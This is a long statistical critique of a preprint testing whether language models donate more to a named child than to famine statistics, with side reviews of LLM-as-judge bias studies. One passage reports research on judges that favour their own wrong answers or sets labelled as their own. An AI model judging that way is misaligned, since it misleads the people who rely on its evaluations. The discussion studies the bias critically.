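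Raiyan describes the result as psychophysical numbing, but a total that falls is a better fit for Dickert and colleagues' formula for a collapse of compassion:

R = X × N^(−b)

With X = $3.29 for one victim and R = $2.38 for three million, b is about 0.02, so each tenfold increase in the number of victims lowers the donation by about 5 per cent. This decline is very gradual and reaches 91 cents only because the range of victim numbers is so wide.

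The number of victims also explained little of the variation between donations. A logarithmic curve accounted for 6 per cent of it and a straight line for 2 per cent. The number accounted for about a third of the variation in Llama 3 70B's donations, but none in those of Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B. Some versions of the text added a comparison to make the number easier to picture, such as a large football stadium filled with 100,000 children. This raised donations somewhat for the two largest groups, but they still received less than the smaller ones.

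According to the preprint, a rational donor's gift would rise in proportion to the number of victims, or at least keep rising. A donor with only $5 can't give proportionally over this range, and if $5 does the same good whatever the size of the disaster, the donation needn't rise at all. So the flat response of Granite and Qwen3, which Raiyan calls total scale neglect, could be correct, but giving less when more children are starving is a mistake.

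### Ratings of larger and larger amounts

A $5 donation can't show whether a model values a thousand lives more than ten, so other tests are needed. In an early informal one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was asked what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that made each affected employee lose one working day a week. The model's answer stayed the same once the problem affected more than a quarter of the workforce. But when all the questions came in a single conversation, with the model's earlier answers in view, the recommended spending grew with the size of the problem.

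That model is long out of date, but Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found a similar contrast in newer ones. They studied money, not lives. Models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The researchers then fitted a curve of the form

rating = β × x^ρ

where x is the amount and β sets the overall strength of the response. If ρ is 1, the rating is proportional to the amount. The smaller ρ is, the less difference a larger amount makes.

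When nine instruction-tuned models rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. The usual estimate for people is about 0.88, although it comes from choices between gambles, not ratings. With ρ = 0.2, a £12 win is rated only 2.3 times as high as a 20p win, although it is 60 times as much money. Marks and Vollberg then tested two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in conditions that made it easier to compare amounts. They also repeated the test with percentage changes in a stock's price. The table gives the approximate range of ρ.

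| What the model could see | Gambling | Stock trading |
|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One amount, with its own earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All the amounts together | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

The models gave nearly proportional ratings on the same scale when they saw all the amounts together, so the limits of the scale can't explain why their ratings flattened when they saw only one amount at a time.

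If judges treat numbers of victims the way they treat pounds, a judge that scores one appeal at a time may respond only weakly to the size of a disaster, even if it would rank the same disasters sensibly when shown them side by side. This is an extrapolation and needs to be tested directly with numbers of victims.

Language models may respond weakly to amounts even without instruction tuning. Marks and Vollberg also tested a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found a ρ of only about 0.07. They treat this result as preliminary because it comes from an earlier set of data and only one base model.

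### Choices between lives

A different approach is to have a model choose between outcomes, such as saving ten people in one country or a hundred in another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected many such choices and calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model prefers it. They then described the utility of saving N lives in group X with a logarithmic curve:

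U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here b_X is the utility of saving one person from the group, and a_X sets how quickly utility rises with the number saved. The curve often fitted very well. It implies that going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from a million to ten million. Each additional life adds less utility, but the total keeps rising, unlike the donations in Raiyan's experiment.

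The two results are compatible because adding victims in the donation experiment made the problem larger but left the gift at $5, while a larger number in these choices meant that more people survived.

A single choice shows which outcome a model prefers but not by how much, so the method estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently the model chooses one outcome over the other. If a model always prefers to save more people, its choices establish the order of the outcomes but give little evidence of how much more it values one than another. The curve therefore does not establish that a model values the ten-millionth life at almost nothing.

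Mazeika and colleagues also used the curves to calculate exchange rates, or how many lives in one group have the same utility as one life in another. They report that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Setting the two utilities equal shows where such a number comes from. If both groups have the same a, then

N_X / N_Y = exp[(b_Y − b_X) / a]

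Suppose b is 0.5 higher for group Y. The exchange rate is about 1.6 lives to one if a = 1 and about 12 to one if a = 0.2, even though only the response to numbers has changed and the preference between the groups is the same. A moderate preference between nationalities can therefore produce a large exchange rate in a model that responds weakly to numbers.

The calculated exchange rate also depends on how the choices are worded. In later informal tests, rewording them made GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities much weaker. So the ten-to-one rate is better evidence that the model answers such questions inconsistently than that it would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

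More recent models also choose consistently. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Most of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different countries, religions or animal species, and the rest were political policies. The calculated utilities predicted about 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing.

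The next experiment tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome ranked either high or low in the model's own preferences. Three language-model judges compared the entries without being told which outcome the sponsor would fund.

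The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the preference made no reliable difference. When the prompt directly urged the model to do well, its entries won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with those from an ordinary prompt. The judges could evidently detect better work, so the lack of a reliable difference for preferred outcomes wasn't due to an inability to detect it.

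A preference that appears when a model chooses between lives may therefore not influence what the model does on a different task. But Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations. The study's results for performance on other tasks were mixed or showed no effect.

### Whether reported distress explains the donations

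Raiyan also tried to find out why identified victims received more. In the eighth experiment, the models rated five feelings of distress, such as being worried or upset, and five of empathic concern, such as sympathy or compassion, on scales from 1 to 7. Raiyan then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the increase in donations was associated with an increase in each kind of feeling.

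For a single feeling, the calculation divides the total effect of identification, c, into two parts:

c = c′ + ab

Here a is how much identification raises the reported feeling, and b is how much donations rise with the feeling when identification stays the same. Their product, ab, is the indirect effect of identification on donations, and c′ is the rest of its effect. When there are two feelings, each has its own indirect effect.

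Ratings of distress and empathic concern together accounted for about a third of the total effect of 0.41, with distress contributing 0.111 and empathic concern 0.024. Neither explained the remaining 0.28 or so. Raiyan sees a parallel with Kogut and Ritov, who also found that distress predicted people's contributions better than sympathy did.

But the prompts asked for the donation first, so the distress rating can't have caused the donation, though the donation could have affected the rating. The equation assumes the direction of cause without testing it, so it would produce an indirect effect either way.

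Human participants also often report their feelings after they donate, but a person can feel distressed before writing anything down. Something inside a model might likewise affect both the donation and the rating, and a reasoning model may work out all its answers before it writes the first one. The ratings don't measure that process directly. Raiyan acknowledges that they might reflect an internal state, repeat what people would be expected to report, or result from the prompt's format.

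Identification raised donations more for eight children than for one, even though its effect through reported distress was stronger for the one child. Something other than reported distress must therefore have contributed more to the increase for the group.

Marks and Vollberg avoided the problem of order by collecting ratings and choices in separate tasks. When the models rated each amount alone, most rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the reverse of the usual pattern in human choices. If those ratings guided decisions, the models should have been unusually willing to gamble. But in their choices, the difference between gains and losses largely disappeared. A model's own ratings did not predict its choices reliably better than the amounts of money did.

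Such ratings show how a model describes an outcome in terms of feelings. Marks and Vollberg stress that the ratings are not evidence that models feel anything. The same caution applies to ratings of distress about a sick child, although that situation is very different from gambling for a few pounds.

A better test, which Raiyan proposes, would check whether texts about identified victims activate a model's emotion-like internal representations more strongly than statistics do. Even that would show only a correlation. To show that such a representation causes larger donations, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken it directly while keeping the appeal the same, and see whether the donation changed.

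## How reliable the measured differences are

According to Raiyan, language models favour a named child about twice as strongly as people do. The preprint's appendix gives the results separately for each temperature, and these suggest a smaller average effect and far fewer independent answers than the main text does. The recalculations below are not Raiyan's, but they use only numbers from the preprint.

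### The trials behind the headline

For the first experiment, the main text reports d = 0.223, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 3,726 trials. These three numbers don't fit together. For two groups of equal size and N trials in total,

t = d × √N / 2

With 3,726 trials, t would be 6.8 and p about 10⁻¹¹. A p of 2 × 10⁻⁶ needs a t of about 4.75, which gives

N = (2 × 4.75 / 0.223)² ≈ 1,800

Another statistic in the preprint gives nearly the same number. The test of whether the effect differs between models has 1,823 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of trials minus the 32 averages being compared (16 models with two kinds of appeal). That makes 1,855 trials, about half the stated total.

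The appendix has results for all 3,726:

| Temperature | Trials | Named child | Famine | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 876 | $3.62 | $3.32 | $0.30 | 0.243 |
| 0.7 | 2,850 | $3.52 | $3.40 | $0.12 | 0.096 |

Weighting the two rows by number of trials gives a d of about 0.13 and a gap of 16.6 cents, compared with 27 cents in the main text. This d is close to the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis found in people, so the claim that the effect is twice as large in models no longer holds. The effect in models would still be larger than in people if the later correction by Maier and others is right and people show almost none.

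If the headline trials are half of the full sample, the gap in the other half was only about 6 cents (2 × 16.6 − 27). Donations in that half averaged about $3.00, close to the amounts in the later experiments, which always told the model to answer as a study participant. The first experiment also included trials with no assigned role, so the role may explain why the two halves differ.

Three later experiments used the same role, donation question and appeals, so their comparisons were almost identical, but their gaps were 36, 16 and 17 cents. Each average comes from roughly 1,000 answers, and if those answers were independent, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as that between 36 and 16 cents. The experiment with the 36-cent gap also asked whether the model knew about the identifiable victim effect, which could have affected the donation if both questions were in the same prompt.

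### Ten runs that may be one answer

Raiyan ran each text three times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 0.7. The appendix lists 100 answers for most models at the higher setting, which is consistent with five versions of each appeal, each run ten times. The average of 50 whole-dollar donations can be any multiple of 2 cents, but for the 13 models with complete data, all 26 averages are multiples of 20 cents, such as $2.80, $4.20 and $4.60. Several models always gave $5, which explains some of these averages, but 12 of the 26 are not whole dollars. We would expect this pattern if all ten runs of a text gave the same answer, because each average would then be an average of five whole numbers.

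The effect sizes fit this explanation too. GPT-5.2 gave an average of $3.00 to the named children and $4.00 to the famine victims, with d = −1.565. Suppose it gave $3 in response to every named version and $3, $3, $4, $5 and $5 in response to the five famine versions, with ten identical runs of each. The squared deviations from the two averages add up to 0 and 40, so

s_pooled = √[(0 + 40) / 98] = 0.639

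d = (3 − 4) / 0.639 = −1.565

The calculation can't recover the individual donations, because other answers would give the same d, for example $2, $3, $3, $3 and $4 for the named children and $3, $4, $4, $4 and $5 for the famine. But for each of the nine models with complete data and a gap at this temperature, some set of five whole-dollar answers per appeal, each repeated ten times, reproduces both averages and the published d to three decimal places.

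Identical repeats add no information, although a test that counts them as separate answers treats them as if they did. Here they multiply t by 3.5. For GPT-5.2, 100 independent answers would give a t of −7.8, while five texts of each kind give

t = −1 / √[0.5 × (1/5 + 1/5)] ≈ −2.2

where 0.5 is the pooled variance of the ten answers. The p-value is then about 0.06 instead of far below 0.001. The table repeats this calculation for the other models at temperature 0.7.

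| Model | Gap | d | p, 100 separate answers | p, one answer per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $2.20 | 2.64 | < 0.001 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2 | −$1.00 | −1.57 | < 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $0.80 | 1.14 | < 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.00 | 1.11 | < 0.001 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $0.80 | 0.89 | < 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 235B | $0.80 | 0.89 | < 0.001 | 0.24 |
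| DeepSeek R1 | −$0.40 | −0.53 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −$0.20 | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

Only GPT-OSS-120B still shows a clear difference. At temperature 0, the larger tuned Llama would too, with a p-value of about 0.004. A t-test on ten whole-dollar answers is rough, and a high p-value doesn't show that a model treats the appeals equally. But these results mean the preprint's count of eight models significantly favouring the named child is probably too high.

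None of this proves that the runs were identical. A model could give one answer such a high probability that sampling at temperature 0.7 never changes it. But then the same answer should also appear at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, the results at the two temperatures are very different. Both facts would make sense if the software stored one reply and reused it ten times. The individual answers would settle the question, and Raiyan lists the processed data as public.

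According to the method section, the analysis treats repeated runs as replicates and gives each model equal weight. But the headline p-value is what about 1,800 independent answers would produce. If we instead treat each model's gap in the main table as one data point, the 16 gaps average 30 cents, with a standard error of 20 cents (p ≈ 0.15). Much of the uncertainty comes from the smaller base Llama, which often failed to answer in the required format and gave $1.60 less to the named child. Without it, the average is 43 cents and p is about 0.02. That is moderate evidence that models on average favour these named children over these famine statistics.

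Repeating a question also helps less than it seems to when the answers vary. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), three small open models each scored translations five times. For the noisiest model, the standard deviation from sampling was 0.346 for a single score and 0.274 for a majority vote of five. Averaging five independent scores would have cut the single-score figure by more than half, although a majority vote isn't an average. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise reports that combining repeated samples into a jury adds little when the samples' errors are correlated.

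A software fault can produce a significant result as easily as a real bias can. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a study in Turkish and English in which judges had to tell accurate answers from invented ones. A length limit meant for the judges' replies also applied to the model writing the invented answers, and cut them to a few words. This produced a large, statistically robust effect of 32 points across the two languages. More runs would have made the effect look more certain without revealing the fault.

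### When temperature reverses the result

Two of the models reverse direction between temperatures, and a third shows an effect at only one of them.

| Model | Gap at 0 | d at 0 | Gap at 0.7 | d at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.40 | 0.44 | −$1.00 | −1.57 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −$0.40 | −0.39 | $2.20 | 2.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −$0.20 | −0.68 | $0.00 | 0.00 |

Raiyan offers a different explanation for each case. GPT-5.2 may have competing objectives of helpfulness and utilitarian fairness, with the temperature determining which one prevails. GPT-OSS-120B's most likely answer reflects cost-effectiveness, while random sampling produces other answers that favour the named child. Claude's preference for the famine victims fits Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles.

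The differences at temperature 0 are too small to need such explanations. With five texts, a single answer that was $2 higher or lower would produce an average gap of 40 cents. Claude's result matches a donation of $2 to one of the named children and $3 in every other case. GPT-OSS-120B's shift between the two temperatures is much larger and harder to explain by one odd answer, but if the ten runs at 0.7 were copies, it too depends on five answers to each kind of appeal.

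The main text weights each temperature by its number of runs. GPT-5.2's published gap of −$0.68 therefore averages +$0.40 from three runs at temperature 0 and −$1.00 from ten runs at the other temperature. With equal numbers of runs, it would have been −$0.30, and GPT-OSS-120B's gap would have fallen from $1.60 to $0.90. Raiyan chose three runs at temperature 0 to save money, which is sensible, but the size of the published effect depends partly on that choice.

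An average over temperatures also doesn't help people who use a judge, because they will run it at a single temperature. A charity that sets the temperature to 0, for example, needs to know the gap at that setting.

### What a ceiling does to the effect size

When a model's answers don't vary within each appeal, d is undefined. This happened with the two models that always gave $5 and with Kimi K2.5 at temperature 0.7, which gave $5 to the named child all ten times and $3 to the famine all ten times. An undefined d can therefore mean either no difference or a complete separation between the appeals.

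Kimi's overall d of 1.56 is the largest in the main table and appears in the preprint's abstract. It comes from 35 answers, whereas most models gave 130. At temperature 0, where Kimi's answers did vary, the gap was 17 cents.

In the experiment on reasoning before answering, the larger tuned Llama had a d of 6.37 in one condition because it gave $5 to almost every named child and hardly varied its donations to the famine. A $1 gap with a pooled standard deviation of 16 cents or a $2 gap with one of 31 cents would give about the same d. Raiyan recognises that this value is an artefact of the $5 limit and doesn't measure a proportionally large preference.

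At temperature 0, four models have an effect size of exactly 0.683, positive or negative, though their gaps are 20 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and 40 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Granite 3.3 8B and DeepSeek V3. All four fit the same pattern, in which nine of the ten texts received the same donation and one received a different one. If the odd donation differs by $2 instead of $1, the gap doubles and so does the standard deviation, which leaves d unchanged. In data like these, d shows that one text received a different donation but not how large the difference was.

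The limits of a scale can also create a false difference between judges. Researchers often compare one gap with another, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose two judges mark appeals as urgent or not urgent, and a name multiplies the odds of "urgent" by 1.5 for both.

| Judge | Urgent without a name | Urgent with a name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, strict | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| L, lenient | 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points |

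For Judge K, the odds go from 1 to 1.5, and for Judge L from 19 to 28.5. The comparison makes Judge K look more biased by 8.4 points, even though the name multiplies both judges' odds by 1.5. Judge L already marks nearly everything as urgent, so its rate can't rise much. The same distortion can occur when one judge reads both mild and severe cases, or when a new version of a model rates more generously than the last.

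One remedy is to model the odds instead of the raw scores. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this with Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing:

log(odds of rating k rather than k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ − μ

Here θ is how strongly the text has the quality being rated, δ is how hard the question makes it to earn a high rating, α is the judge's strictness, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step up to rating k. The last term, μ, is any extra strictness a particular judge shows on a particular question. For appeals, a researcher could add a term for the name and see whether it differs between judges after allowing for each judge's strictness. The name term would be the same for Judges K and L, log 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

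The statistical model assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale, which may be wrong. It also can't be used to measure differences for a judge that gives every appeal the maximum rating, because those ratings don't show how the judge would rate the appeals if the scale went higher.

Kapetanovic and colleagues used a simpler check in their study of judges exposed to an earlier score. Scores fell, but this could have happened because judges started near the limit of 5 and had little room to rise. The researchers measured how far each model's usual score on each task was from the limit. Drops tended to be larger near the limit, but scores that started well below it still fell by 0.227 on average (95 per cent interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the ceiling didn't fully explain the drop. The intervals allowed for similarity between scores from the same task, and repeated runs of the same appeal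 need the same adjustment.

### Models that know the experiment

The appeal about Rokia is famous enough that models may recognise it. Raiyan asked 16 models whether they were aware of the identifiable victim effect, and reports that 94.5 per cent identified and defined it correctly. This must be a percentage of answers, because no whole number of models out of 16 gives 94.5 per cent. The question named the effect, which made it easier to answer.

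A model trained on descriptions of the effect may not recognize a test for it. If it does, its response could shift in either direction. It might repeat the published result and give Rokia more, or try to be consistent and give the famine at least as much. The first would look like a strong bias and the second like unusually fair judgment, but neither would show how the model rates an appeal it has never seen.

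Some trials replaced Rokia with Moussa or Amina, but the judge may still recognize the famous appeal because the sentences around the name stay the same. A better check would be to run the original appeals alongside new ones with the same structure and compare the gap in ratings between named and counted victims. If the gap appears only with the original appeals, recognition is a likely cause.

Researchers can also check whether a model has probably seen the test material in training. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) ran this contamination check on judges that scored public essays, with synthetic material for comparison, and flagged none of the 22 cases it examined.

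### Prompts and baselines

The way a prompt presents an appeal can change its score, even if the appeal is unfamiliar. Oh and Demberg found that trivial edits altered models' moral choices, but in scenarios with no moral conflict the models were accurate and stayed accurate when the wording changed. A judge may therefore pass an easy check, such as rating a dying child above a mildly ill one, and still give unstable answers when two appeals describe equal need.

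Missing answers can also distort a comparison if one version produces more of them than the other. In their first replication, Oh and Demberg excluded about a fifth of the replies because those replies didn't clearly choose either case.

Judges of ordinary text are sensitive to presentation too. In the study of translation judges, swapping the order of the two candidates changed between 47 and 63 per cent of verdicts. The rating scale is another possible source of error. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges of sentiment and toxicity with twelve combinations of prompt and scale, and repeated a toxicity analysis without the −3 to 3 scale to check whether that scale was driving the results. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found only modest changes from reordering the scoring criteria or relabelling the scores, except in one small model.

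Not all of these effects would distort a comparison between named and unnamed victims. If a scale raises every score by half a point, the gap stays the same. The gap can change when a feature of the prompt, such as an option that always comes first, affects one version more than the other. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) measures this kind of sensitivity by reversing the scale, so that low numbers mean what high numbers meant before, and converting the answers back. It then compares their disagreement with the original scores to the disagreement between repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. A change in the gap after such a reversal would suggest that the judge is responding partly to the numbers on the scale.

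Research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, shows how much a missing baseline can matter. Earlier studies found that judges often vote for their own answers even when they are wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suspected that the judges were simply confused, because a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. As a baseline, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and subtracted the judge's tendency to vote for that answer from its tendency to vote for its own.

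Only 51 per cent of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. A model's apparent preference for its own wrong answers fell from 30 to −6.5 per cent for one small Qwen model on a reading test, and from 43.5 to 22.9 per cent for a Gemma model on a helpfulness test. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from a test in which judges rated sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had chosen each set, but they gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

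The donation experiments included no control edits, so they have no equivalent baseline. Subtracting the effect of an irrelevant edit might leave most of the identifiability gap or very little of it. Judging by the self-preference results, some findings would probably hold up after this subtraction and others would not.

### What a replication should report

A replication should publish every answer with its exact text, model version, temperature and run number, as *LLM Judges as Raters* did for 110,571 calls. Readers could then check within minutes whether ten runs had produced ten separate answers or one answer repeated ten times.

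Researchers should report the gap in points or dollars as the main result, along with d and the share of answers at each end of the scale. They should calculate the interval around the gap by resampling whole texts and whole models, so that repeated runs don't make it too narrow. They should also report each temperature separately and fix the weights for any combined figure before collecting data. The number of trials reported with each analysis should be the number used in it, and if an analysis uses only a subset, researchers should explain why they chose that subset.

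The report also has to include the answers that the analysis left out, the gap after irrelevant edits, and separate results for familiar and unfamiliar appeals.

A finding of no difference needs as much support as a finding of bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which examines tests for demographic bias, tried to reproduce a published result in which one group's advantage in ratings reversed when models answered in a different format. The reversal didn't appear, but the interval around the relevant estimate ran from −0.15 to 0.17 points, wide enough to include a reversal of the published size. The paper therefore also calculated the largest advantage in ratings consistent with its data, which was 0.084 points, just below the published 0.090.

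Researchers studying named victims could decide in advance how large a gap in ratings would matter. If a gap of three points out of 100 would change which appeals a charity funds, then an average gap of two points, with an interval from −1 to 5, could mean either no bias or enough bias to change the funding.

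## Whether the effect carries over from donating to judging

On average, language models gave slightly more to a named child than to victims described by statistics. Raiyan infers that models used to evaluate grants or recommend triage may favour individual stories in the same way. This inference holds only if the tendencies behind a model's donations also affect its ratings and a judge's instructions don't remove them. If both are true, a judge will tend to rate a named victim above an unnamed one in equal need.

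Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the effect carries over from donating to judging. Searches of recent preprints found no study in which language-model judges rated the same need with and without a victim's name, or compared a named victim with counted ones. The searches also found no such test of models that grade the severity of harm. The case for a carry-over therefore depends on evidence from other tasks, and some of that evidence is against it.

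### From giving to rating

The same model reads the same text in both tasks, so a story that affects its donation could plausibly affect its score. Raiyan cites Anthropic research that identified emotion-like representations inside a model, such as ones for fear and distress, and found that they influence its behaviour. If Rokia's story activates a representation of distress, that could raise both a donation and a severity rating. But the research didn't test appeals like hers.

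A donation also depends on things that shouldn't affect a severity rating, such as the promise in Rokia's appeal that the money will change her life. A model could give her more because of that promise and still rate the famine as the greater harm. Raiyan also acknowledges that the models bear no real cost, and that their donations might reflect conventions about how generous people sound instead of stable preferences. A model that has learned to write generous replies about sick children won't necessarily rate their illness as more severe.

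In Raiyan's first experiment, a model's donation did correlate with its ratings of its own feelings, at 0.35 for named children and 0.59 for famine victims. But each correlation comes from one kind of appeal, so neither shows that the named child received higher ratings. Adding a point to every rating of the famine would leave both correlations unchanged. Differences between models could also produce the correlations, since a model that always gives $5 and reports strong sympathy raises them without favouring either kind of victim.

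The experiment with one child or eight allows a rough estimate of how much identification changed a rating. In Raiyan's mediation analysis, identification raised donations by 41 cents, and about 11 cents of this was associated with higher reported distress. Raiyan gives distress a weight of 0.66 in predicting donations. If this means 66 cents for each extra point, identification raised reported distress by

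0.111 / 0.66 ≈ 0.17 points

on a scale from 1 to 7. That is about 3 per cent of the scale's range, while 41 cents is about 8 per cent of the $5 range. So the ratings probably moved in the same direction as the donations, but less, and a model may have chosen them to match the donation it had just made.

People's donations don't always match their ratings either. Donors in the study by Small and colleagues gave far more to Rokia than to the famine victims, but they didn't report significantly stronger feelings.

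The effect is most likely to carry over when the judge's question resembles the donor's. For example, recommending how much money each case should receive is nearly the same task that Raiyan's models did. The donation results are weak evidence about how a judge will rate the severity of a child's malnutrition, because that task is very different.

### Participants, advisers and judges

Most of Raiyan's prompts gave the model the role of a study participant, not an evaluator. In experiments 2 to 10 (48,229 of the 51,955 trials), Raiyan told the model to answer "naturally and honestly", based on its "genuine reactions". A model may respond by imitating a participant, even if it would score the two appeals equally against a list of criteria.

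A judge's prompt usually contains criteria and a scale, not a request for a personal reaction. Changing a model's role from donor to judge could therefore change the gap between its responses to a named victim and to many counted ones. Raiyan cites a study by Gupta and others in which assigning social or demographic personas to models introduced reasoning biases for more than 80 per cent of the personas tested.

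The first experiment varied the model's role and the question. Some prompts assigned no role, and others made the model a participant or an adviser. Questions about what a typical person should give or what the model would advise someone else to give are closer to judging, because the model isn't deciding what to do with its own money.

Raiyan doesn't report separate results for any role or question. The tables that list each model at each temperature cover only 1,823 of the experiment's 3,726 trials, and most models have just enough answers in them for one role and one question. The published results for each model may therefore come from a single combination of role and question, which the preprint doesn't identify.

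Even the adviser's prompt seems to include part of the donor's prompt. According to the appendix, the first seven experiments share a standard opening in which the model learns that it has just earned $5. A model acting as adviser would have read this before being asked what another person should do with their own $5.

Comparing the roles would still be useful, and would need no new trials if the data show which prompt produced each answer. If advisers showed the same gap as participants, the gap would be less likely to come from imitating a donor. If only participants showed it, there would be little reason to expect it in a judge.

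### When models rate a victim

The closest published rating task is in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*. The task tested the virtuous victim effect, people's tendency to see a victim as more moral than an otherwise identical person who hasn't been harmed.

In the minor-harm scenario, a college student named Lucia has classmates over to study, and one of them, Ariana, asks to borrow Lucia's iPad. Ariana gives it back in one version and breaks it in the other. Models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on two 9-point scales, which the study combined into one score. Lucia does the same things in both versions, so her score should not change.

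| Model | Lucia's iPad is returned | Lucia's iPad is broken | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |

The average increase is about 1.1 points, roughly twice the 0.5 points found in people. The models had no money to give, so their unusual responses to victims evidently aren't limited to donations.

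However, Lucia has a name in both versions, and she is the only potential victim in either. The effect comes from whether someone has been harmed, and everyone in a famine appeal has been harmed or is in danger. A judge with this bias might see both Rokia and the children in Malawi as more moral, without favouring Rokia over the children. The minor-harm result comes from a single story, to which each model gave ten valid answers per version.

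One explanation of the human effect, the justice-restoration hypothesis, is that seeing victims as moral motivates people to help them and to punish whoever harmed them. Models may have learned this connection from human writing, but the study included no questions about helping.

A second scenario, about sexual assault, adds little because several scores reached the maximum. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman the maximum 9.0 in the version without an assault, so being a victim couldn't raise her score. Gemini's score rose 2.1 points, from 6.9 to 9.0, in the version where the woman had at first consented to intimacy, but the study's comparison with people lists the increase as 1.1.

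The same study shows why results about money may not predict ratings. When models set compensation for employees who had suffered discrimination, they awarded 1.6 to 3.1 times as much if the employer was prestigious. When they rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10, replacing an expert witness from Yale with one from Ohio State changed the average by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. The cues and cases differed, so the form of the answer may not explain the contrast. But a sum of money with no upper limit leaves much more room for a large bias than a ten-point scale does.

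Details about a victim can also matter in a legal judgment. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a test of judicial fairness, found that the victim's education and political background significantly predicted the output of Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence for gender and religion was weaker (p-values of about 0.07), and a study that tests so many details will produce some results like these by chance. These findings suggest that a name could affect a judge by hinting at the victim's sex, religion or social background.

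### Changes in wording and source

Models sometimes react more strongly than people to the wording of a moral question. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheung and others in which framing shifted models' responses in moral decisions by 45 per cent and people's by 5 per cent. So even though identifying a victim has little or no effect on people, it could have a larger effect on models. But deciding what to do in a dilemma is a different task from rating a text.

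Kapetanovic and colleagues also cite Germani and Spitale (2025), who found that agreement fell from 95 to 15 per cent when models evaluated identical text attributed to different sources. This task is closer to judging than donating is, and the result shows that a label alone can matter greatly. But there can be good reasons to trust one source more than another, whereas a victim's name gives no comparable reason to rate her hunger as more severe.

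### Irrelevant details in what a judge reads

Research on language-model judges gives good reason to doubt that instructions make a judge consider only the listed criteria, so instructions may not protect against a naming effect.

Ye and colleagues tested 12 kinds of bias with CALM, a framework that compares a judge's output before and after a small change to what it reads. The change should leave the quality of the answers as it was. For most of the biases, the judge picks the better of two answers, then picks again after the change. The robustness rate is the share of cases in which the verdict stays the same:

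RR = (cases with the same verdict before and after the change) / (all cases)

A judge can also change its verdict at random, so Ye and colleagues repeated the original comparison unaltered. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. If the robustness rate is clearly lower, say 70 per cent against a consistency rate of 90 per cent, then altering the comparison probably affected the judge.

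The table shows both rates for two of the changes. To change the emotional tone, another model rewrote an answer to a maths or science question in a tone such as cheerful, fearful or frustrated. The irrelevant detail was a remark added to the instruction, such as a statement that one answer's author loves pasta with homemade tomato sauce.

| Judge | Factual questions, repeated | Emotional tone added | Open-ended questions, repeated | Irrelevant detail added |
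|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8% | 80.4% | 90.6% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.0% | 65.3% | 85.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 69.9% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| GLM-4 | 97.0% | 67.9% | 88.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.9% | 66.0% | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.4% | 65.1% | 90.4% | 78.5% |

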